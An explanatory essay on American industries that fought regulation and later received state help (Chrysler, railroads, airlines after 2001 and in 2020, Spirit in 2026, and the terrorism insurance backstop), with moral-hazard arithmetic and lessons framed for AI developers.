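# Industries that resisted regulation and then sought state help in a crisis, and what they suggest about AI developers

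## Why would an industry that fights oversight ask the state for help?

Firms commonly oppose some of the rules meant to limit the harm they can do, arguing that the rules are costly or needless. When a crisis threatens them, the same firms often turn to the government for money, guarantees or legal protection. Airlines, insurers, banks, carmakers and electricity companies in the United States have all done so since the 1970s. This pattern is relevant to the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have opposed some rules and asked for others, and which might need the state's help after a disaster involving their systems.

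In the summer of 1979 Chrysler, the smallest of the three big American carmakers, was both fighting regulation and seeking federal help. In a letter of July 12 it was still disputing a decision by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, to deny it a one-year exemption from a safety standard for some of its 1982 cars. Within weeks its chairman, John Riccardo, was asking Congress for $1 billion in tax refunds. He blamed the company's losses on federal safety, mileage and emission rules. According to Time's *Can you spare a billion?*, the sum was exactly what meeting those rules would cost Chrysler up to the autumn of 1980.

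Riccardo could oppose safety standards and request a rescue without changing his mind. A safety standard costs the carmaker money on every car, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise be killed or injured in crashes. A rescue keeps the firm alive, while taxpayers, creditors or rivals pay for it. A company that considers only its own finances will oppose the standard and request the rescue for the same reason.

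Chrysler's supporters used the old complaint about regulation as a reason for aid. Bickley (2008) recounts in *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979* that they said General Motors and Ford could spread the cost of federal standards over longer production runs, so Chrysler "deserved" compensation. Opponents replied that most of the cost came from fuel-efficiency standards, and that expensive gasoline would have forced Chrysler to build more efficient cars anyway. A study for the California Air Resources Board, covering 1975 and 1979 to 1981, found that emission rules had only a minor effect on total new car sales. This does not refute the point about production runs, but it makes the rules an unlikely main cause of Chrysler's collapse. The company had also waited until 1977 to build a small car.

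### What the state can give and what it can ask

In the narrow sense, a bailout is public money, credit or guarantees that keep a firm or industry from failing. The state can also help in other ways, some of which never appear in a budget.

| Form of help | What the state does | Who carries the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Pays the firm and expects no repayment | Taxpayers |
| Loan or loan guarantee | Lends, or promises to repay private lenders if the firm does not | Taxpayers, if the firm defaults |
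| Share purchase | Buys part of the firm | Taxpayers, if the shares fall; existing owners, whose stake shrinks |
| Liability cap | Limits by law what the firm must pay the people it harms | Victims, or taxpayers if the state compensates them |
| Insurance backstop | Promises to cover losses beyond some point | Taxpayers, if losses get that far |
| Suspended rule | Lifts or postpones a duty | The people whom the rule protected |
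| Federal preemption | Overrides state laws with a national one | People whom a stricter state law protected |

One industry may receive several of these kinds of help. American railroads were losing traffic to highways and airlines in the 1950s, and their leaders wanted subsidies, mergers and permission to close unprofitable routes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Assistance to Troubled Industries*, Congress responded in 1958 with loan guarantees and gave a federal commission sole authority over service cuts, removing state agencies from the decision. In 1970 it relieved the railroads of their duty to run intercity passenger trains and created Amtrak to run them. Later in the decade a public body bought shares and other securities in Conrail, the company that took over the bankrupt lines of the Northeast and Midwest.

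State help usually comes with conditions. Congress's auditors have studied what past rescuers asked for, and *A Framework for Considering Federal Financial Assistance* (Dodaro, 2008), by their acting head, recommends four protections. Managers, workers, suppliers and lenders should all give something up. The state should have the power to approve the firm's plans and major new contracts. It should take collateral, with first claim on it. It should also be paid for its risk through fees or shares. This payment can be a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, which lets the state profit if the firm recovers.

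Chrysler got its aid on such terms. Congress chose loan guarantees over tax refunds. According to Bickley, a board led by the Treasury Secretary could issue the guarantees only if the company, its banks, its workers and others provided at least $1.43 billion. The board could inspect every document and had to approve any sale of an asset worth more than $5 million. Chrysler borrowed $1.2 billion of the $1.5 billion available and repaid it in 1983, seven years before the deadline. The government sold its Chrysler warrants for $311 million.

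The Congressional Research Service cautions against calling that a profit. It says the better test is what a private investor would have charged for the same risk. By that test, a guarantee that cost the Treasury nothing may still have been a large subsidy.

Dodaro's four protections protect the state as a lender but leave the rules the firm had been fighting unchanged. A rescuer who cares about those rules has to ask for more, such as safety duties, pay limits or new supervision. The Chrysler law included one such condition, an energy-saving plan that satisfied the board. In *Chrysler Corporation Statement*, the banker Wriston told senators in November 1979 that a company may welcome individual attention from Congress when it comes with a guarantee, but that once Congress was used to dealing with single firms, it would be pressed to treat them more harshly.

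### Moral hazard and the promise that nobody believes

Firms that expect help in a crisis also have a reason to take more risk beforehand, because someone else will bear part of the loss. This is called moral hazard. Suppose a company can choose a safe project that earns $10 million for certain, or a risky one that earns $20 million nine times out of ten and loses $150 million the tenth time. The risky project is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = $3 million on average, so a company that bears its own losses, and has the assets to pay them, picks the safe one. If the owners expect the state to cover everything beyond the first $30 million of losses, the risky project is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = $15 million to them. They switch to it, which leaves taxpayers with an expected cost of $12 million.

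The owners don't need to be certain of rescue to prefer the risky project. If they put the probability of rescue at p, the risky project is worth 3 + 12p million dollars to them, which is more than the safe one once p passes about 58 percent. Conditions on the rescue make the risky project less attractive. If the owners are sure of rescue but expect it to cost them a further C million dollars in surrendered shares and lost control, the risky project is worth 15 − 0.1C million, and the safe one is worth more once C passes 50. After a disaster they would still accept terms that harsh, because refusing would cost them another $120 million. In this example, a state that could commit in advance to terms costing the owners between $50 million and $120 million could save the firm and still deter them from choosing the risky project.

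A government would like to promise in calm years that it will rescue nobody, but firms don't believe it because they can foresee that rescuing them will be the better choice in a crisis. Economists trace this commitment problem to *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which illustrates it with a flood plain. The government does not want houses there and would prefer not to build dams. But if people build there anyway, protecting the houses becomes worthwhile. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

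In the two-period version of their model, people act now (x₁) and later (x₂), the government sets policy now (π₁) and later (π₂), and S measures social welfare. X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond to policy. The best later policy satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The last term measures how the expectation of later policy affects what people do now. A government that waits until later to decide leaves that term out, because people have already built the houses and its decision can't change how many. The same equation describes a bank rescue, with reckless lending in place of the houses.

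When Penn Central, the largest railroad, asked for a handout in 1970, the government ignored the plea, according to Time, and the company went bankrupt. The government later provided about $7 billion in assistance for Conrail, according to the Congressional Research Service, including about $3 billion that went to the estates of the bankrupt railroads.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a binding rule, which *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) applies to banks. If supervisors merely say that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, bankers will let their capital fall, because they will suspect that supervisors would rather keep a failing bank open than pay to liquidate it. A 1991 law therefore requires American supervisors to act once a bank's capital falls below set thresholds. The paper also gives the case for discretion: a strict rule would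 deny help to the victims of a flood that nobody could have foreseen, while an official with a reputation for keeping his word could help them without starting a building boom.

A firm is too big to fail when people expect the state to rescue it, whatever the state has said, because its collapse would hurt too many others. Such a firm may not need to ask for help in public. Chrysler got its loan guarantees only after intense debate in Congress, but the 1984 rescue of the Continental Illinois bank reportedly took place behind closed doors among bank regulators, as Congress's audit office noted (GAO, 1984).

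The state is in effect everyone's insurer of last resort, and it often collects no premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the term charity hazard for the moral hazard that arises when firms count on such free help. In the example above, a $12 million premium would remove it, because the risky project would again be worth only $3 million to the owners. Governments rarely price the risk that well. Trout still sees some merit in the crudely priced American backstops for nuclear accidents and terrorism, because a predictable public promise led private firms to carry more insurance themselves. An explicit, limited backstop may do less damage than an unspoken one.

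Money-market funds, which investors use much like bank accounts, received state help in two crises, and their industry resisted regulation in between. The Treasury guaranteed the funds in 2008. Four years later, opposition from the asset-management industry blocked the chief securities regulator's plan to make them safer, according to Treasury & Risk's *Where Do Money Fund Reforms Stand* (2013). Milder reforms followed in 2014, but in March 2020 investors pulled out again and the Federal Reserve set up new support, as regulators recount in *Request for Comment on Potential Money Market Fund Reform Measures*. The industry body IDC objects that the Treasury imposed the 2008 guarantee on the funds. That is a fair correction to the claim that the funds asked for it, but the moral hazard remains because it depends on what investors and managers expect, regardless of who asked.

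### Which rule, which firms, and when

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his account, industries want cash from the state, but they also want it to keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. The drawback of cash is that newcomers rush in to share it. Oil import quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year or more, when half as much in cash would have pleased the refiners equally, and Stigler explained that existing refiners would have had to split the cash with every new one. Airlines had also benefited from entry control, because the board that licensed them had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.

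He tested the idea on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to them. Limits were looser in states with longer rail hauls, where trucks threatened railroads least. The length of rail hauls, the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads together accounted for about half the variation between states in limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel ones. This is fairly good evidence that rivals shape rules, but weak evidence that industries acquire most of them. Fifty years after the article appeared, an essayist in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms, as when the Dodd-Frank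 Act of 2010, meant to make banks safer, brought costs that drove many small banks out of business.

Stigler is now associated with the term "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* notes that he never used it in his article. Capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses the word only if a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. By that definition, an industry can capture policy by weakening rules as well as by obtaining them. Most of the experts interviewed for that paper about American AI policy worried about weak rules or none.

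Chrysler had fought safety and emission standards, but it sought federal loan guarantees and, in 1981, joined General Motors and Ford in calling for limits on Japanese car imports. The Reagan administration obtained those limits, and some critics credit them, more than the loan guarantees, with Chrysler's recovery. The chairman of General Motors opposed federal aid to Chrysler, arguing that such aid shielded companies from competition. Wriston also opposed it, and used his testimony to complain that bank regulation might as well have been designed to suppress competition among banks.

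An industry's attitude to regulation also depends on timing. The Washington Examiner's *Please stop being surprised when businesses say ‘Regulate me’* lists companies that asked for rules, including the insurer Allstate in 2009 and Goldman Sachs, which said in 2010 that it supported higher capital requirements. Both requests came just after a financial crisis. Saying that an industry "resisted regulation" therefore explains very little without naming the rule, the firms and the date.

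### Three kinds of crisis, and the cases nobody remembers

Crises also differ in who caused them. When an outside shock such as a terrorist attack or a pandemic hits an industry that did little to bring it on, a rescue creates less moral hazard, though it may still encourage firms to keep less cash in reserve. The worry about rewarding recklessness is strongest when a financial collapse results from the firms' own lending, borrowing or trading. When the industry causes an accident such as an oil spill or a reactor meltdown, injured people have claims against the firms. The firms' most pressing need may then be a limit on what they owe, which leaves the people already harmed with less compensation.

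Real cases don't fit neatly into these categories. The Congressional Research Service counts the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 as an external shock, alongside the attacks of September 11, 2001, which is roughly right for carmakers but not for the banks. ProPublica's *Government Bailouts* notes that the airlines were in financial trouble before the attacks. The railroads had been in decline for decades, which fits none of the three categories. A firm asking for help has good reason to describe its crisis as an external shock, as Riccardo did when he blamed regulations.

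These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the firms that asked for help and, mostly, got it. The Congressional Research Service examined eight episodes between 1957 and 2019, chosen because the government had given aid. ProPublica's list is a list of bailouts. GAO's *Guidelines for Rescuing Large Failing Firms and Municipalities* (1984) drew its lessons from Conrail, Lockheed, Chrysler and New York City, all of which had received aid. These sources mostly leave out firms that asked and got nothing, firms that failed without asking, and industries that fought their regulators for decades and never had a crisis. They therefore can't be used to estimate how likely an industry is to seek help, or how likely the state is to agree. And since almost every industry has opposed some rule, anyone who looks into the history of a bailed-out industry will find an example of resistance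 to regulation.

The lists are better evidence on the narrower question of what firms request in a crisis and on what terms the state agrees. Even there, a refusal is more informative than another rescue, because it shows where the state's willingness ends. Refusals are scarce, perhaps partly because they don't always last. The government refused to rescue Penn Central, but within a few years it was paying for the railroads.

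## What did the airlines ask for in 2001 and 2020, and what did they give up?

American airlines have received two large federal rescues this century, one after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and one during the Covid pandemic. In the years before the attacks, they had repeatedly resisted proposals for tighter airport security.

Security was largely the airlines' job at the time. They had to screen passengers under rules from the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, and mostly hired contractors to do it, as investigators explained at the 9/11 Commission's *Public Hearing* (2004). The contractors generally paid the minimum wage. Their staff turnover at major airports averaged 126 percent a year in the late 1990s, as Pasternak reported in *FAA, Airlines Stalled Major Security Plans* (2001).

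In July 1996 a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Investigators eventually blamed fumes in a fuel tank, but the first suspicion was a bomb, and President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore. Within weeks of the commission's first 20 recommendations, Congress approved over $400 million for explosives detectors and other equipment (Gore Commission, 1997). Measures that would cost the airlines time or money moved more slowly.

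One such measure was to match every checked bag with a passenger on board, so that nobody could put a bomb on a flight without boarding it. The commission wanted this on all domestic flights within 60 days, and Aviation Week's *Airlines, Gore Commission Discuss Positive Baggage Match Test* listed it among the industry's biggest concerns. The Air Transport Association, the large airlines' trade group, predicted long delays and persuaded the commission to settle for spot checks. The delays might have been modest. Public Citizen's *Three Recent FAA Aviation Security Regulations Failed to Adequately Protect Public* cites an FAA-funded study that put them at an average of seven minutes on 14 percent of flights, and the cost at 25 to 52 cents per passenger.

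The trade group also objected to fingerprinting screeners and other staff with access to secure areas. It had hired William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to testify against the idea in 1992. The FAA eventually required background checks only for applicants with gaps in their work history. When the agency drafted standards for the screening companies, airlines objected to the cost, and the rule was still unpublished at the time of the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* quotes a longtime FAA security official, who told the commission that the airlines' approach was "decry, deny and delay".

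Yeoman's *Airline Insecurity* (2002) blames industry leaders for scuttling or weakening nearly every significant reform of the previous dozen years. Pasternak's account spreads the blame more widely. The FAA was slow, the Postal Service resisted screening mail, and the airlines did not oppose computerized passenger profiling. It is doubtful that the measures they did oppose would have stopped the attacks. The Gore Commission did not discuss suicide hijackings, and a hijacker who boards with his own bag passes a bag-matching test. Checks before boarding flagged all five hijackers of American Airlines Flight 77, three through the profiling software and two for inadequate identification. But FAA rules required extra precautions only with checked bags, and three of the five had checked none. Screeners could let through knives with blades under four inches. The industry did fight oversight, but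 that is weak evidence that its resistance caused the disaster.

Three weeks after the attacks, when Congress had already passed the rescue, a vice president of the airlines' trade group said the attacks had not led the group to rethink any of its positions on airport security.

### What Congress gave in eleven days

Within days of the September 11 attacks, airline executives asked Congress for cash, credit and protection from lawsuits. They got some of each in the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which President Bush signed on September 22, 2001.

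In 2001, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in grants to compensate them for the September 11 order grounding all civilian flights and for losses from the attacks through the end of the year. Each airline's share depended mostly on its flying capacity and could not exceed its actual losses. Congress also offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, for which airlines had to apply individually.

Protection from lawsuits may have been worth more to the airlines than either the grants or the loan guarantees. Congress capped what an airline could owe for the attacks at the insurance it had carried, about $1.5 billion per plane. Without a cap, claims from the dead, the injured and the owners of the destroyed buildings could have exceeded everything American and United owned. Because the capped amount might not have covered victims' claims, Congress also created a compensation fund, and families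 who claimed from it gave up their right to sue the airlines. The fund paid out about $7 billion, more than the grants. Part of that money helped the airlines by removing claims against them, but estimates of the bailout's cost rarely include it. The Transportation Department also began insuring airlines against further attacks when private insurers withdrew cover.

Congress asked for little in return for the grants. The Transportation Secretary could require airlines that took aid to keep serving the places they had served before. Congress set no condition on jobs, and the airlines laid off tens of thousands of workers that autumn. Limits on executive pay applied only to airlines that took a loan guarantee.

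### A board that mostly said no

The guarantees came with a stricter process. Congress gave the decisions to an Air Transportation Stabilization Board, with one voting member each from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Transportation Department. An airline had to show that it had suffered losses from the attacks and could not reasonably get credit elsewhere. The board also examined whether the airline's business plan offered a good chance of repayment. The purpose of the help, according to the board's rules in the Federal Register (2001), was a "safe, efficient, and viable" aviation system.

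NBC News' *U.S. board frugal with loans to airlines* describes many split votes on the board, with the Treasury against, the Transportation Department in favor and the Federal Reserve's Edward Gramlich deciding. The first important case was America West, which needed a $380 million guaranteed loan to avoid bankruptcy in January 2002. In exchange, the board took warrants for up to 33 percent of its stock. The trade journal Aviation Strategy called such terms unexpectedly onerous and thought they would put other airlines off. Delta and American did stay out, partly because the government wanted shares. Both could borrow elsewhere, which gave them a good outside option, meaning what a party gets if it makes no deal.

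In 2002 the board refused National and Spirit (Airline Business, 2002). It refused United three times. According to the magazine CFO, United first asked for $1.8 billion in guarantees, and the board judged its business plan inadequate. United then filed for what was then the largest airline bankruptcy. In June 2004 the board turned down a request for $1.6 billion, largely because airlines could by then raise money on the markets again. It soon rejected a final request for $1.1 billion. United replied that the board was in effect telling it to find the money on its own (Business Travel News, *ATSB Closes Door On UAL*). United did so and left bankruptcy in early 2006.

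United's case is better evidence than Penn Central's that a state can hold to a refusal, since no loan followed. The refusal still had a public cost. In 2005 United handed its pension plans to the federal pension insurer, which had to cover about $6.6 billion of promised benefits, and employees lost some of what the plans owed them.

In total, the board approved about $1.5 billion of the $10 billion available and rejected as many airlines as it helped. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called that stingy and argued that the transport system needed more. But the board's job was to lend where private lenders would not, and United's exit from bankruptcy suggests that the board judged the market correctly in its hardest case.

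All six airlines that received guarantees paid fees and issued warrants. The guarantees helped some of them. Aloha had repaid its $45 million loan in full by April 2005, according to the Air Transportation Stabilization Board's *Recent Activity*, and America West was healthy enough that year to merge with US Airways. ATA, which also received a guarantee, went bankrupt in 2004. The board received fees and warrants for its $1.5 billion of guarantees, but the Treasury got no shares for the $5 billion in grants.

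### The government takes over the checkpoints

In November 2001 Congress passed a separate law that created the Transportation Security Administration and replaced private screeners with federal employees. This was the largest change in how the state oversaw aviation after the attacks, but Congress did not make it a condition of aid, because the airlines already had their grants.

It is also hard to call the change a sacrifice. The airlines lost control of screening, which they had tried to run cheaply, but they would no longer be blamed when it failed. Passengers began paying a security fee on their tickets. Airlines had to contribute too, but Congress capped their payments at what they had spent on screening in 2000, when the service was poor and wages were low. The airlines had for years called tighter screening too expensive, and after the attacks the federal government imposed it and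 bore most of the added cost.

### The payroll money of 2020

Air travel collapsed in March 2020 as the pandemic spread, and by mid-April about 96 percent fewer people were passing through American airport checkpoints than a year before. The airlines had just had their best decade in memory, and critics quickly criticized how they had spent the money. Bloomberg calculated that the biggest American airlines had used 96 percent of the decade's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, to buy back their own shares. Buybacks return money to shareholders and leave a firm with less to fall back on.

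In 2020, Airlines for America, formerly the Air Transport Association, asked for about $58 billion for passenger and cargo airlines, half in grants and half in loans. On March 21, its members' chief executives told Congress they would lay off nobody until the end of August if they got the grants. If they also got the loans, they would accept limits on executive pay and stop buybacks and dividends while the loans lasted.

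The CARES Act, which became law six days later, closely matched the request, and the airlines had volunteered most of its conditions. Congress provided $29 billion in payroll support for passenger and cargo airlines and made another $29 billion available in loans. The act moved the end of the ban on layoffs from August to September, barred buybacks and dividends for a further year, limited high salaries and let the Transportation Secretary require airlines to keep up service. It also let the Treasury ask for a financial return.

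The Treasury's return was small because its warrants were tied to only a small part of the aid. An airline that received $1 billion in the first round had to repay $270 million, or 30 percent of everything above the first $100 million, at 1 percent interest for the first five years. It kept the rest. Its warrants covered shares worth a tenth of the repayable part, or $27 million, at the price of early April 2020. If the shares later doubled, the Treasury would make $27 million on $1 billion of aid. Congress added two more rounds, bringing payroll support for passenger airlines to $54 billion. The Treasury collected $556.7 million from selling its warrants, about one cent for each dollar of support, according to Reuters' *Budget airlines pitch US government assistance on $2.5 billion relief plan* (2026).

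The condition against layoffs protected jobs only until it expired on September 30, 2020. American and United then began laying off about 32,000 people, and called them back after Congress paid for another round of aid in December. The condition also did not cover voluntary departures. Thousands of workers took buyouts or early retirement, and by the summer of 2021 several airlines were short of staff.

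The separate loan program reached few firms. Congress authorized up to $46 billion for aviation and other businesses, and GAO, which audited the program, counted 267 applications and 35 loans totaling $21.9 billion. GAO suggested that any future program have clearer goals and timelines. Delta again borrowed privately rather than use the program, and so did Southwest, though both took the payroll money.

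| Term | 2001 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $5 billion in grants | $54 billion in payroll support for passenger airlines, mostly grants |
| Credit | Up to $10 billion in guarantees; the board approved about $1.5 billion | Up to $46 billion in loans, including to other businesses; the Treasury lent $21.9 billion |
| Public share in a recovery | Fees and warrants from the six airlines with guarantees; nothing for the grants | Warrants worth $556.7 million when sold |
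| Jobs | No condition | No involuntary layoffs while each round of support lasted |
| Routes | Transportation Secretary could require service | Transportation Secretary could require service |
| Executive pay | Two-year limit on pay above $300,000, only with a guarantee | Limit on pay above $425,000 for all recipients |
| Buybacks and dividends | No condition in the act | Ban, which later rounds extended to September 2022 |
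| Lawsuits | Cap at insurance cover, with a public fund for victims | No cap in the airline provisions |
| New safety or security duties | None in the act; federal screeners under a later law | None in the airline provisions |

Congress attached more conditions to the 2020 rescue than to the 2001 one and took a smaller financial share. The 2001 board could demand a third of America West because the airline was close to bankruptcy and the board was free to let it fail. In 2020 the whole industry needed money at once, and Congress wanted the payments to reach workers quickly. An airline that refused the payments over the price might have begun layoffs within days.

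### Whose fault was the empty sky?

The airlines' defense is that they caused neither the terrorist attacks nor the pandemic. Both times, the government also helped stop the flying, with the grounding order in 2001 and with travel bans and stay-at-home orders in 2020. This is a strong argument for the 2001 grants, which Congress designed partly as compensation for the grounding order. It also partly answers the complaint about buybacks, because no sensible airline keeps enough cash to survive a year with hardly any passengers.

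The defense is weaker on who should have borne the loss. The airlines were in financial difficulty before September 2001, and shareholders who had benefited from a decade of buybacks could have lost more in 2020. Christopher Sununu, the head of Airlines for America, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that some airlines would probably have gone bankrupt in the pandemic without federal help. That is likely, but airlines can keep flying in bankruptcy. United flew for more than three years under court protection, and its old shareholders lost almost everything. It is harder to know whether several big airlines could have found the money to fly through bankruptcy at the same time, with empty planes, and that uncertainty is the best reason to think the state had to step in.

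In the same testimony, *The 30,000 Foot View*, Sununu (2026) praised deregulation at length and said the government should not "micromanage" the market. Six years after the rescue, his trade group's view of oversight had not changed.

### Spirit's bailout that never came

The argument about outside shocks came up again in 2026. After the United States went to war with Iran in February, the price of jet fuel rose from $2.12 to $4.16 a gallon by May, according to Reason's *How both Biden and Trump helped kill Spirit Airlines* (2026). Spirit, a low-fare airline, was already in its second bankruptcy, and a court had blocked its sale to JetBlue in 2024.

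The Trump administration negotiated for weeks over a rescue of Spirit Airlines worth up to $500 million. In return, the government could have taken warrants for as much as 90 percent of the company, according to Transport Topics' *US Could Own Up to 90% of Spirit*. That was far more than it asked of any airline in 2001 or 2020. Some officials did not want to put money into a company with Spirit's record, and others could not find a source for the money. Klein (2026) reports in *Inside Spirit Airlines’ failed ‘Hail Mary’ to the Trump administration* that the Defense Department rejected using a wartime production law. Spirit's creditors would not agree to the deal either, and the airline shut down on May 2.

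Smaller rivals had meanwhile asked for $2.5 billion to cover their extra fuel costs and offered warrants in exchange. Their trade group called the fuel price an "extraordinary external shock", a phrase the big airlines might have used in 2020. The big airlines opposed a bailout this time. Their trade group, Airlines for America, objected that it would punish carriers that had cut their own costs and reward those that had not, according to Reuters' *After Spirit collapse, Duffy says no need for US budget airline bailout* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the budget airlines could still raise cash privately and didn't need the money, but that the government would be a lender of last resort.

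Canada did offer help, announcing in June loans of up to 150 million Canadian dollars for each airline. The terms were close to the American ones of 2020. Recipients had to limit dividends and executive pay and keep their Canadian jobs, but they also had to commit to buying Canadian (Reynolds, 2026, *Ottawa offers millions in loans to airlines struggling with high jet fuel*). WestJet, one of the country's largest airlines, said the same day that it "strongly opposes" the offer (Van Dyk, 2026, *WestJet ‘strongly opposes’ Ottawa’s loan proposal amid rising fuel costs*).

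## Why were insurers helped after September 2001 and Enron refused?

In the autumn of 2001, while the airlines were collecting their grants, property insurers asked Washington to share the cost of future terrorist attacks, and they got a program that still exists. Enron, a Houston energy trader and then the seventh-largest company in America, asked officials to speak to its bankers and credit raters. The officials declined, and Enron was bankrupt by December.

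### An industry that preferred state regulators

States had long regulated American insurers. The Supreme Court threatened that arrangement in 1944, when it ruled that insurance was interstate commerce and therefore subject to federal antitrust law. Insurers and state commissioners turned to Congress, which passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945. Under the act, states still regulate and tax insurers, and a federal law overrides a state insurance law only if the federal law deals specifically with insurance. Federal antitrust law mostly does not apply where a state regulates the business. By 2001 some large insurers wanted the option of a federal charter because dealing with fifty states was expensive, but most of the industry still defended the state system.

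Before September 11, commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, according to the Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, reimbursed about two-thirds of that and then began to exclude terrorism from their contracts. Insurers then excluded it from their own customers' policies, and most state regulators let them. Lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism cover, so construction projects stalled (Insurance Journal, 2026).

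Insurers wanted different help than the airlines did. They were paying their September 11 claims and wanted help only with future attacks. They were also in a good position if the government refused, because they could stop selling terrorism cover. The main exception was insurance for workplace injuries, where state law does not let insurers exclude terrorism.

### How the backstop works

Congress took fourteen months to agree on the backstop, partly because Republicans and Democrats disagreed about limiting lawsuits after an attack. President Bush signed it into law as the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002.

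The act obliges insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. Insurers set the price, subject to state law, and customers may decline the cover. In return, the Treasury shares the losses from any attack that its Secretary certifies as terrorism. Under the terms in force in 2026, the Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from such attacks pass $200 million in a year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned in the covered lines the year before. The Treasury then pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the other 20 percent. Once total insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes anything more, and the victims bear the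 rest.

If an insurer earned premiums P and suffers a loss L greater than its deductible, the Treasury therefore pays

F = 0.8 × (L − 0.2P).

Suppose an attack costs one insurer $2 billion and nobody else anything, and the insurer earned $1 billion in premiums the year before. Its deductible is $200 million, and the Treasury pays 80 percent of the remaining $1.8 billion, or $1.44 billion. The insurer pays the other $360 million on top of its deductible, for a total of $560 million.

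The Treasury then recovers its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, a process called recoupment. The act makes the industry and its customers responsible for losses up to a threshold, $58.7 billion for 2026. If losses stay below that, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of what it paid. In the example, that is about $2 billion, or 0.6 percent of one year's premiums in the covered lines. Every customer in those lines pays the surcharge, including those who declined terrorism cover.

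Taxpayers are at risk mainly in much larger attacks. If insurers with combined premiums of $150 billion suffered a $100 billion loss, and each was past its deductible, the deductibles would total $30 billion. The Treasury would pay $56 billion and the insurers $44 billion, including those deductibles. The insurers' share would be $14.7 billion below the threshold, so the Treasury would have to collect 140 percent of that shortfall, or about $20.6 billion. The Secretary would decide whether to recover any of the remaining $35 billion.

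### What the Treasury never charged for

In return for its backing, the government required insurers to offer terrorism cover and kept the right to recoup its payments, but it charged no premium in advance, as a private reinsurer would have. The Treasury Department estimates that insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025. The program never paid a claim in that time, because no Treasury Secretary certified an attack. Insurers still bore a real risk, since they would have had to pay the deductibles and the 20 percent share, but the Treasury bore the most extreme part of the risk without charging for it.

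Sam Whitfield of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, says the program has run "at virtually no cost to taxpayers" (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). That is true of the money paid out so far, but the promise to pay may itself have been a subsidy, as with Chrysler's guarantees.

The federal government did not gain supervision of insurers either, and they kept the state regulators they preferred. The 2002 act expressly preserved the authority of state insurance commissioners, apart from a few matters such as the definition of terrorism. Congress did not even require the Treasury to collect regular data from insurers until 2015. NAIC (2026), the association of state commissioners, still described its members as the industry's primary regulators when it wrote to the Treasury in support of the program.

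### Did it produce more cover, or less care?

Terrorism insurance is now widely available, and a substantial majority of commercial policies include some. It costs between 1 and 2 percent of total premiums in the covered lines. The people the Treasury consulted credit the program, but most were insurers, brokers and large policyholders who benefit from it.

The best natural test came when the federal terrorism insurance program briefly lapsed at the end of 2014. Senator Crapo's office (2026), in *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, says that exclusions insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect at once and cover became effectively unavailable. This is good evidence that insurers would not sell the same cover without the federal backstop. It is weaker evidence about how a private market would develop over several years, because Congress renewed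 the program in less than two weeks.

In a 2004 study, the economists Jeffrey Brown, David Cummins, Christopher Lewis and Ran Wei tracked share prices through the events that led to the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. They found that the act was at best neutral for property insurers, who lost the option of refusing to sell terrorism cover, and that shares in other affected industries, such as construction and banking, mostly fell. One possible explanation they gave was that investors had expected more generous help after an attack than the act promised. If so, an explicit backstop can reduce the expectation of a bailout.

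There is less evidence on care, meaning how much owners spend on guards, barriers and other protection. Trout argues that insurance reduces accidents only when insurers' efforts to control customers' risks outweigh the moral hazard that cover creates. The deductible gives insurers some reason to make that effort, but above it an insurer saves only 20 cents for each dollar of damage that better security prevents. Some policies include terrorism cover at no extra charge, so many owners would save little on their premiums by hiring more guards.

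Insured owners who take less care are also harder to condemn when the risk is terrorism than when it is fire. The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani pointed out in 2005 that guarding one building well may just send the attackers to another. Some private spending on protection therefore moves the harm without reducing it, and subsidized insurance may usefully discourage that spending.

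### A temporary program in its third decade

Congress created the program for three years but has renewed it four times, in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019. The renewals have mostly moved risk back to the insurers, which has made the program a better deal for taxpayers but no easier to end. In 2003 the deductible was 7 percent of premiums, and the Treasury covered 90 percent of losses above that. A minimum industry loss, of $50 million, first applied in 2006.

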